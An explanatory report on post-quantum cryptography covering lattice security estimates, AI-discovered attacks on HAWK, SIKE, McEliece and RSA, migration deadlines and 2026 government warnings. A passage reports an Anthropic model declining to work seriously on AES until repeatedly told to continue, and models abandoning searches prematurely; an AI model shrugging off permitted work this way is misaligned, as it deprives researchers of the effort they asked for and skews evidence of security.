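After MATZOV's report, NIST argued in late 2022 that the smallest version still belonged in category 1, because accessing the enormous memory an attack needs would add to a real attacker's work. NIST cited an analysis of another lattice scheme, NTRU Prime, in which accounting for memory added about 40 bits to the difficulty of an attack.

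Daniel Bernstein, one of NTRU Prime's designers, objected in an October 2023 post called *The inability to count correctly*. He accused NIST of multiplying two numbers that it should have added. The 40 bits came from an analysis that counted each sieve step as a single operation and its memory access as equivalent to about 2⁴⁰ gates. But the gate count had already expanded each step into about 2²⁸ gates, by the designers' figures. Adding 2²⁸ gates for arithmetic to the equivalent of 2⁴⁰ gates for memory access gives barely more than 2⁴⁰ per step, while multiplying them gives 2⁶⁸. On these round numbers, memory adds 12 bits to the gate count instead of 40.

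Bernstein also said that NIST's decisions had favoured Kyber over a competitor, NTRU. Dustin Moody, who led the NIST project, told New Scientist that NIST disagreed with the analysis and that the question had no scientifically certain answer. The final standard, published in August 2024, left ML-KEM-512 in category 1 but recommended ML-KEM-768 as the default.

Bernstein is right about the arithmetic, and later work suggests that memory access adds even less to the difficulty of an attack. The 40-bit estimate assumes that each step fetches data from a random place in memory, so that on a two-dimensional machine the overhead grows with the square root of the memory's size. In 2024 Samuel Jaques rearranged the sieve so that processors mostly work on data stored nearby. He found that memory then adds nothing to the exponent of 0.292 on a three-dimensional machine. On a two-dimensional machine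 the exponent rises to 0.3113, which adds about eight bits at b = 406. His more detailed estimates for two-dimensional machines add between 7 and 23 bits, depending on the version of Kyber.

Adding seven bits to the 2^139.5 gates of the 2025 dual attack would bring ML-KEM-512 back above 2^143, but this is only a rough guide because Jaques did not analyse that attack. ML-KEM-512 is therefore within a few bits of AES-128 and could be on either side of it. If it fell short by 3.5 bits, the attack would take about one eleventh of the work of an AES-128 key search, which is still far out of reach. However, ML-KEM-512 is the smallest version and has little margin if someone finds a better attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July 2026 an attack by one of Anthropic's models roughly halved the block size needed to break HAWK, a lattice signature scheme.

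### A quantum algorithm for module lattices

For years, quantum algorithms that exploited the algebraic structure worked only on ideal lattices, which have rank 1. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski showed in 2017 that a quantum computer could quickly find fairly short vectors in many of these lattices, but the vectors were much too long to break an encryption scheme. The method also did not apply to ML-KEM's lattices, which have a higher rank. The algorithm in Ngo's talk runs in quasi-polynomial time on a problem closely related to learning with errors, but it needs quasi-polynomially many samples, and the known conversion from standard learning with errors yields only polynomially many.

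On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for module lattices of small rank, which unreleased Claude models had found. It had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. CIRG, a review group of 21 cryptographers, gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) log n)

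for rank k and degree n, leaving out factors polynomial in the length of the input. If k stays fixed while n grows, the time is quasi-polynomial, whereas sieving takes exponential time. The group treats this as separate from the slightly subexponential classical attacks that others derived from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

At n = 256, log₂ n is 8, so a running time of n^(c log₂ n) equals 2^(64c), where c depends on the rank. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and found that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, which puts c well above 15. The attack would compete with sieving, which takes about 2¹⁴⁰ to 2¹⁵⁰ gates, only if c fell to little more than 2.

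The new algorithm would eventually beat sieving if designers made the polynomials longer. Suppose, generously, that it took exactly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations at n = 256 and that ML-KEM-512 kept its rank of 2. With the degree n doubling from one size to the next, the algorithm would first beat sieving at n = 4,096, where it would take about 2²²⁵⁰ operations.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising k while keeping their polynomials the same length, and the computation the new algorithm needs grows exponentially with a power of k. FN-DSA, a third lattice scheme from NIST, keeps its lattice at rank 2 and raises its degree from 512 to 1,024, so it is closer to the case that the algorithm handles best. CIRG's figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does not cover FN-DSA. Ryan judges that the results do not break FN-DSA either, but that cryptographers should reassess the strength of all three schemes.

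### Unstructured lattices

Three companion papers from Anthropic support schemes without the algebraic structure, and CIRG says the findings strengthen these schemes' theoretical foundation. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured schemes. Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists, but confidence in AES also comes from failed attacks, and here the same models had just succeeded on a related problem.

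Part of the older theoretical foundation is Regev's theorem that an efficient algorithm for random instances of learning with errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice. The module version has a similar theorem, but its conclusion covers only module lattices. The new algorithm makes the module guarantee less reassuring, because module lattices of a fixed small rank now look much easier for a quantum computer as n grows. Neither theorem helps to choose a key size, because both reductions are far too loose.

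Unstructured lattices have also had an asymptotic setback. In September 2026, Hu and two colleagues published a subexponential algorithm for attacking them. The algorithm needs either very small errors or a very large modulus, and it also needs somewhat more equations than unknowns. An ML-KEM-512 public key supplies only 512 equations in 512 unknowns.

### How experts judge the result

Nobody quoted in the first days of coverage thought the algorithm endangered keys in use. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says that the attacks need quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Cloudflare has a stake in the answer because it already protects much of its traffic with ML-KEM, but CIRG's estimate supports its claim. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes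 an MIT cryptographer saying the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Yael Tauman Kalai, also of MIT, agreed that it would not threaten today's encryption, while the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called the result "very significant", in Constantin (2026), *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*.

Experts disagree more about the future. Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). Otto reports that Anthropic still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and says the key question is whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Ben-Sasson, in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), also sees no immediate threat but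 thinks the breakthrough is too important to dismiss.

Scott Aaronson was the most pessimistic. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written hours before the paper came out, he said that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He agreed that the constants made the attack impractical, but pointed out that researchers often improve constants. He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, and recalled asking in 2022 why NIST would not accept larger keys in return for a problem less likely to have a clever solution.

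Aaronson and CIRG use "hard" in different senses, so their statements are compatible. Aaronson means how the resources needed for the attack grow with n, and CIRG means the resources needed at n = 256. After reading the paper, Aaronson added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the algorithm's dependence on rank. A practical attack would need a new idea about rank or a much smaller constant in the exponent. Meanwhile, Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that the US National Security Agency and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI have urged a fast move to post-quantum schemes.

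## How far do estimates fall when a better attack is found?

An estimate such as 2¹⁴³ gates for AES-128 is the amount of computation the best published attack needs. An attacker who can't do that much computation can't run that attack, but might discover a better one. Formal security definitions cover undiscovered attacks too, but numerical estimates have to start from known algorithms. In 2022, researchers showed that two schemes meant to match the security of AES-128 could be broken on an ordinary computer in less than three days. In 2026, AI models began finding new attacks too.

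### Attacks that exist but nobody knows

For some targets, an efficient attack certainly exists, but nobody knows what it is. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, gives the example of a hash function. Collisions must exist, even among strings barely longer than the digest, so a program that just prints one always finds a collision. For SHA-256, it would need to store only about 64 bytes. The statement "no efficient algorithm finds collisions in SHA-256" is therefore false. People who say this mean that nobody knows how to write the program. In the same sense, a program that prints the two PDF files shown to collide under SHA-1 in 2017 already existed when NIST published SHA-1 in 1995.

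For a fixed hash function that has collisions, a program that prints one exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. Theorists usually avoid this difficulty by giving the hash function a random public key, so that nobody can build the collision into the program in advance. Rogaway objects that NIST never picked SHA-1 at random from a family of functions. He prefers to keep the function fixed and change the theorems. Proving that a collision finder exists if an attack on the protocol exists is empty, because the collision finder exists anyway. His theorems give an explicit procedure for turning an attack into a collision.

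Suppose a signer hashes each message and signs the digest, and a forger produces a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. If the forged message's digest matches that of a message the signer did sign, the forger has found a collision. If not, the forger has broken the underlying signature scheme. So anyone who knows how to forge signatures also knows how to do one of these two things.

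RSA keys are random, so no program can have the answers built in, and there may be no efficient attack. But nobody has proved this, and in practice trust in RSA also depends on people having failed to find one.

Published estimates can also lag behind what some people already know. Anthropic showed its attack on the signature scheme HAWK to the scheme's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. Between those dates, a few people knew that the official estimate was wrong. Other estimates may also be out of date. According to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026), US agencies have heard from AI companies about weaknesses in current systems but have not named the algorithms. The review group CIRG advises on such disclosures, but when it was formed, its website did not explain how it would choose cases or publish its findings (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group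 in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow and SIKE were candidates in NIST's post-quantum competition. Rainbow is a signature scheme from 2005. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. The equations have a hidden layered structure, and the signer, who knows it, can fix some unknowns and then easily find the rest. NIST chose Rainbow as a finalist in 2020. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. It worked against the smallest parameters from the competition's second round, which the designers had placed in the same security category as AES-128. Traces of the layers remained in the public equations, and Beullens used them to reduce the problem to a much smaller set of equations.

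SIKE was a method for agreeing on a key, based on an idea from 2011. Each user's secret was a map called an isogeny from a public elliptic curve to another curve. The best known attack searched for the map from both curves until the two searches met. SIKE's designers carefully estimated the computation and memory this attack would need, which let them choose shorter keys. In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to another round of review. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had a program that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

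An hour on one core is about 2⁴³ clock cycles. Even if every cycle used a million gates, the attack would take only about 2⁶³ gates, 80 bits below the 2¹⁴³ that breaking SIKE was supposed to require.

The estimate for SIKE was accurate for the attack it was based on. But SIKE's users also had to publish where their secret maps sent certain points, so that the other side could complete the calculation. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a theorem from 1997 to find the secret maps. The general problem of finding a map between two curves still appears hard.

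### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice signature scheme from 2022 with short signatures and simple arithmetic. NIST advanced it to the third round of a later competition in May 2026, after two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it was not an expert on lattices and mostly managed the project.

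The attack exploits a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not settled whether an attacker could find one. Two copies of the model tried the idea, and one made it work while the other rejected it too early.

| Scheme | Idea published | Estimate before the attack | Cost after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, smallest version | 2005 | about 2¹⁴³ gates | 53 hours on a laptop |
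| SIKE, smallest version | 2011 | about 2¹⁴³ gates | about an hour on one core |
| HAWK-256 | 2022 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2022 | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2022 | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates |

The HAWK figures, which come from The Hacker News, fit the formula for sieving. According to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), the attack on HAWK-n reduces to finding shortest vectors in n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512, one search in 257 dimensions takes about 2^(0.292 × 257), or 2⁷⁵, steps. The gate count is 33 bits higher, about the same difference as in the Kyber designers' estimate for ML-KEM-512.

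Anthropic describes the result as effectively halving HAWK's key strength, because the keys would have to be twice as long to provide the old level of security. Measured in bits, the strength fell by 28% to 41%. The attack breaks HAWK-256, a small test version, in a few hours. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK-512 is now 35 bits weaker than AES-128. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. Doubling the key length would have removed much of the scheme's advantage over its rivals.

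### Other attacks that AI has found

The largest drop on paper concerns McEliece encryption, in which the public key is a disguised error-correcting code. A research institute in Abu Dhabi had set a series of challenges, each labelled with the work, in bits, that a simple brute-force attack would take. The highest label solved by the May 2024 deadline was 83. Saarinen's AI experiments led to an attack that solved challenge 252 in just over six minutes on a laptop. Challenge 129, despite its lower label, took four and a half hours on a server, so the labels were a poor guide to real difficulty. The attack works only for particular parameters, which differ from those of the standard version, Classic McEliece.

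Google DeepMind's results on 1,024-bit RSA, from November 2026, are much more modest. Kovacs reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less computation, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* ("Four billion queries for one forgery. AI has tested the limits of RSA"; Antipov, 2026) gives the reduction as a factor of 3.5, or less than two bits. If it applied in full to factoring a single key, the earlier estimate of $28 million would fall to $8 million. If the four billion queries for a forgery have to go to the victim's signing device, a device that signs a million messages a day would take 11 years to answer them.

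AI has also found failures that have nothing to do with the hardness of a problem. Olejnik, in *AI grinding*, describes three published schemes that he examined with AI, some of them together with the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki:

- A scheme for computing on encrypted data added noise to its equations, but a later encoding step could cancel the noise. Ordinary algebra then gives the secret key.
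- A voting protocol let voters make fake receipts to show to anyone who tried to coerce them. The fakes had different statistics from real receipts, so a coercer could tell them apart.
- A commitment scheme is supposed to fix a message in advance without revealing it. This one allowed a multiplier of zero, which turned the check into 0 = 0, so the same commitment could be opened to any message.

A journal had published the first scheme in August, and Olejnik found the flaw that same month, on the day he began looking at it. Longer keys would not have helped with any of the three, because the flaws are in the designs and their proofs. An estimate of how hard lattice problems are to solve applies to such schemes only if the proof connecting them to those problems is correct.

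### What does a discovery cost?

An attack has to be found only once. If finding it takes F units of work and breaking each key then takes c, an attacker who breaks N keys does an average of F/N + c units of work per key. Once somebody publishes the attack, everyone else needs only c units per key.

For HAWK-512, searching for a better attack was far better value than buying hardware. The $100,000 search brought every attacker 42 bits closer to breaking the scheme, whereas a tenfold increase in hardware budget would previously have brought an attacker only 3.3 bits closer. At Bitcoin miners' costs, $100,000 would pay for about 2⁷⁸ hash computations.

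But $100,000 is the price of a search that succeeded. Anthropic also studied the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, and gained less than a factor of ten on each. If every search cost $100,000 and one in a hundred led to a serious attack, each discovery would cost $10 million on average, enough to buy about 2⁸⁵ hashes. Nobody knows the success rate for a scheme such as ML-KEM, and it could be zero, because there may be no better attack to find. Designers therefore can't simply add the price of discovery to an estimate.

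Attacks can also cost much less to find. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen practical attacks on weakened versions of Keccak, the design behind SHA-3, and on hash functions built from AES. The AI models used cost less than $1,000 in total, not counting the computing needed to run the attacks. One attack solved a challenge that had been open for 15 years by finding a collision in a version of Keccak with six rounds, compared with 24 in SHA-3.

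Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Anthropic's model also made an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 200 to 800 times faster, which lowers the security estimate for that reduced version by about 8 to 10 bits. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. This slows down defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to assess every plausible claim, while an attacker can run the program and see whether it produces a key.

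### Are years of failed attacks still good evidence?

Rainbow survived for 17 years before it was broken and SIKE for 11, so years of survival were already an unreliable measure of security before AI models could search for attacks. Who has searched for attacks, and how thoroughly, matters more. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a serious flaw. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 15% if it would detect such a flaw 30% of the time, and to about 2% if it would detect one 90% of the time.

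The attack on HAWK suggests that human review was less thorough than people thought. Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. Green argues that too few people have ever worked on the problems behind public-key cryptography, even old ones such as factoring, for anyone to be sure that no better attacks remain. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about lesser-known ciphers, which analysts neglected while concentrating on standards such as AES and SHA-3.

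*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 191 tasks, mostly drawn from NIST competitions. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five leading models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. The models may have remembered some of those attacks from training, although they were instructed not to. Each model also broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes with no practical attack on record, and memory is a less likely explanation for those results.

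The cryptographer Cong Ling told a NIST forum that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis and, in the worst case, would break every cryptosystem humans have designed. AI also helped find an error in an attack that he had proposed himself. In June 2026 he and three colleagues published what they thought might be a polynomial-time attack on HAWK, which would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's. The attack relied on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with AI models. His program succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at dimension 8 and in none of 51 trials at dimension 16. A quantity that governs the number of attempts had grown about 360-fold, much too fast for a polynomial-time attack, and he traced the error to one of the assumptions.

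Saarinen concludes that security will improve, because "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". Green also sees an advantage in the timing, because the world is only now choosing and installing post-quantum schemes. A flaw that AI finds in a candidate scheme does far less damage than one it finds after billions of devices depend on the scheme. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG, wants researchers to "throw considerable resources in attacking today's assumptions" (Knodel 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*).

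A machine's failure to find a better attack is good evidence that none exists only if the machine searched seriously. Anthropic's model at first refused to work seriously on AES, replying that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It made progress only after a researcher told it several times to keep going. Liu and colleagues say that models often stop searching when earlier papers describe an approach as hopeless. A failed search is also weak evidence of what next year's models will find.

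These results support more confidence in AES than in most public-key schemes. The improved attack on seven rounds still needs 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and full AES has at least three more rounds. Green's explanation is that designers can make symmetric ciphers as messy as they like, but a public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure that its owner can reverse. The attacks on Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK all used such structure, as did the quantum algorithm for module lattices.

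Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, suggests looking for cryptographic foundations in problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit applies to AI too, but it guarantees only that some cases are hard, which is not enough for a cipher. Zhang acknowledges this gap, and his own example of an encryption scheme relies on the unproven assumption that certain quadratic equations are hard to solve.

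## How is the move to post-quantum cryptography being made?

Governments and companies are replacing RSA and elliptic curves before anyone has a quantum computer that can break them, because eavesdroppers can already record encrypted traffic and keep it until such a computer exists. This threat is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In an elliptic-curve key exchange, each side sends a public point and keeps the number behind it secret. Anyone who has the recording and either secret number can compute the session key. Modern browsers and servers soon delete these numbers, so nobody can steal them later. But the public points stay in the recording, and a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could compute the secret numbers from them. Switching to a new scheme afterwards would not protect messages already recorded.

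### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the timing into an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the migration will take, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old scheme. If

x + y > z,

some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose a hospital starts migrating at the end of 2026 and needs four years (y). Its records must stay secret for 15 years (x), and a large enough quantum computer arrives at the end of 2036, ten years after the migration starts (z). Then x + y is 19, which is larger than z. The last records sent under the old scheme, in late 2030, should stay secret until late 2045, nine years after the machine arrives. Because x alone is larger than z, even switching overnight would leave a problem, since an attacker with recordings of records sent since the end of 2021 could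 decrypt them while they should still be secret. The hospital controls only y, and each year it cuts from the migration protects one more year of records.

Nobody knows z, and a better attack on ordinary computers could shorten it without any progress in quantum hardware.

For most signatures, x is close to zero. A forger who gets a quantum computer in 2036 cannot use it to log in to a bank in 2026, so the migration only has to finish before such a computer exists. Long-lived equipment is harder to migrate. If a car's start-up chip accepts only software signed under a key fixed at the factory, and the car stays on the road for 20 years, then y is 20.

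### The new standards and their sizes

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. AES does not need replacing. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are both signature schemes, but SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function, so it would remain secure if lattice schemes such as ML-DSA were broken. The signer builds a huge tree of small keys and publishes only the hash at the top, which makes the public key tiny and the signatures long.

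NIST has chosen two more schemes, FN-DSA and HQC. FN-DSA has much shorter signatures than ML-DSA, but signing uses floating-point arithmetic, which is difficult to implement safely. HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, is a backup for ML-KEM. In June 2026 the US budget director still listed both as possible future standards in a memo to federal agencies, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026).

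| Scheme | Purpose | Public key, bytes | Reply or signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | Key exchange | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key exchange | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| HQC, smallest version | Key exchange | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
| ECDSA on P-256 (elliptic curve) | Signatures | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 |
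| ML-DSA-87 | Signatures | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| FN-DSA-512 | Signatures | 897 | 666 |
| SLH-DSA, shortest signatures | Signatures | 32 | 7,856 |

A secure web connection typically carries five signatures and two public keys. One signature is the server's own, two are on the certificates that authenticate its key, and two are from public logs that have recorded its certificate. The signatures and keys total 448 bytes with P-256 and 14,724 with ML-DSA-44. The whole key exchange takes only 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768.

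### Why key exchange moves first

Replacing key exchange is more urgent than replacing signatures because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and could decrypt it later with a quantum computer. It is also easier. A browser and a server can start using ML-KEM as soon as both have the software, whereas new signatures also need new certificates, new logs and an update to every device that checks them.

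Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said about 70% of UK internet traffic used post-quantum encryption (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic on its network used post-quantum key exchange.

Changing the key exchange protects against someone who records traffic now and decrypts it later, but an attacker who can forge signatures during a connection can pose as the server and carry out the key exchange. Signatures therefore have to change before anyone can forge them. If 256-bit curves are already weak, there may be little time left. Valsorda now regards signatures as urgent too, though he would still start with key exchange.

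### Hybrids

Most systems that have moved to ML-KEM combine it with an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, a hybrid works as follows:

1. The browser sends an X25519 public point and an ML-KEM-768 public key, 1,216 bytes in all.
2. The server replies with its own X25519 point and an ML-KEM ciphertext, 1,120 bytes in all.
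3. Each side computes one shared secret from the curve and one from ML-KEM, joins them together and derives the session keys from the result.

An attacker who learns only one of the two secrets cannot derive the keys.

In a 2019 trial, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in a hybrid with X25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, X25519 still protected any recordings of that traffic. Likewise, if 256-bit curves turn out to be weak, a connection that uses X25519 and ML-KEM-768 will still be as strong as ML-KEM-768.

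A hybrid signature consists of two signatures on the same data, and the recipient must check both. If the recipient accepted either one, a forger would need to break only the weaker scheme.

Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the choice to each agency. Hybrids add code to maintain, and someone will eventually have to remove the older algorithm. But a hybrid key exchange adds only 64 bytes of data, which is worth it for protection against a flaw in a scheme that has been in use for only a few years.

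### Crypto-agility

NIST defines crypto-agility as the capabilities needed to replace cryptographic algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. SIKE and HAWK show why an organisation may need to replace algorithms more than once. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the NCSC stressed agility as part of the migration because cryptography is changing faster than people are used to.

According to Vought's memo, this means administrators should be able to choose the algorithm in a configuration file, without waiting for a new version of the program. Software should also use libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, and the hardware that stores keys must handle both old and new kinds.

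Protocols should let the two sides agree on an algorithm they both support. This allows a downgrade attack, in which someone in the middle of a connection tricks both sides into using the weakest option they share. Administrators must therefore be able to switch old algorithms off completely.

An organisation first has to find out where it uses cryptography. Vought recommends automated tools that search code and network traffic and record each algorithm in a central inventory. Agencies must prioritise replacing or retiring equipment that supports neither post-quantum nor hybrid schemes.

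### The deadlines

In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target for sensitive US government systems (Skadden, 2026). President Trump brought part of this forward on 22 June 2026 with the order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The deadline for high-value and high-impact systems is now 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures. Vought's memo gives the remaining systems until 2035, so Otto (2026) is too broad in describing the federal deadline as having moved from 2035 to 2030.

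National security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, follow separate NSA rules called CNSA 2.0. From 1 January 2027, anything new their operators buy must use quantum-resistant algorithms. According to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, all these systems must be quantum-resistant by 2035. For general use, CNSA 2.0 allows only ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the largest versions.

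| Who | What must change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | from 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Its major systems | 2029 |
| US agencies, high-value and high-impact systems | Key exchange | end of 2030 |
| US agencies, high-value and high-impact systems | Signatures | end of 2031 |
| US federal contractors (planned rule) | Compliance with NIST standards | end of 2030 |
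| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | end of 2030 |
| EU member states | High-risk uses | end of 2030 |
| US agencies | Remaining systems | 2035 |

The UK and EU dates are guidance. In September 2026 the G7 countries told businesses to start preparing (Fadilpašić, *G7 tells businesses to get ready for quantum cybersecurity threats*, 2026). In October the consultant Marin Ivezic counted 162 milestones in 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators kept setting earlier dates (*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, 2026).

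### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems and their suppliers to speed up the migration immediately. It cited quantum computers and a new reason, that AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The NSA asked operators to look for several algorithms, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, and that it did not change its guidance on lattice schemes.

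In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) then urged organisations to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible. Their statement (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026) is two sentences long and contains no technical details.

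On 3 December, Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results, and that the UK had learned of it through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. Officials have not published who found it or how much computation it would save an attacker.

Valsorda argues that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if quantum hardware had also advanced sharply, and the NSA mentioned no such advance. He thinks the list of algorithms suggests that the attack targets 256-bit curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends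 only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not imply that it is weak.

Hurst's objection is a good one, because the NSA would probably have published much the same list with or without an attack on P-256. The list is therefore weak evidence either way. Valsorda's argument about quantum hardware does not depend on the list, but it is evidence only for an attack that runs on ordinary computers, not for any particular target. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Tsai quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who confirmed that his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". Prince's advice covered both RSA and elliptic curves.

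A serious attack may not be an immediate and widespread threat if each key is expensive to break. The rumoured attack on 256-bit curves would cost about $500 million per key, assuming Bitcoin miners' costs and that a step on a curve costs 40 times as much as a hash. A government might pay that for a few valuable keys, but criminals could not use the attack against ordinary bank customers. Whitehouse also expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security", though neither he nor the US agencies have confirmed the rumour.

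### The case for a measured pace

Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, called for faster migration of sensitive and critical systems but "a measured approach" for most others. The NCSC kept its existing timetable. Whitehouse said that people whose devices update automatically will get the new encryption without doing anything. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they too told businesses to move quickly.

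Rushing the change is also risky, because it can lock out users or introduce bugs that are easier to exploit than any weakness in the mathematics. Organisations with little money or few specialists cannot replace everything at once, and waiting until equipment is due for renewal is much cheaper. Anyone who had hurried to adopt SIKE on its own would have had to replace it after it was broken.

These arguments are weak against hybrid key exchange, which usually needs only a software update and keeps the old protection in place. They are stronger against post-quantum signatures, which require sending far more data, and a mistake in a device's permanent key may be impossible to correct. But equipment bought today with only the old signatures may still be in use in the 2040s, which is why the NSA's rule for new purchases takes effect years before its deadline for replacing old systems.

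## Can a classifier resist a bounded attacker where an unbounded one would win?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photo, to one of several classes. Researchers have built classifiers that resist every attacker with limited computation, even though an unlimited attacker would fool them. To do this, they had to attach digital signatures to the inputs, and nobody has shown how to get the same result for ordinary images or text.

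### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to see. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that the classifier does not label y. "Nearby" usually means within some distance ε of x, often the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

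The usual guarantee, certified robustness, is that the classifier gives the same label to every input within distance ε of x. It limits how far the attacker may move the input but, like Shannon's perfect secrecy, does not limit the attacker's computation. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later defeated most defences without a guarantee.

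### A guarantee against unlimited attackers

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into one with a certified radius. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

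R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

alters the result, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

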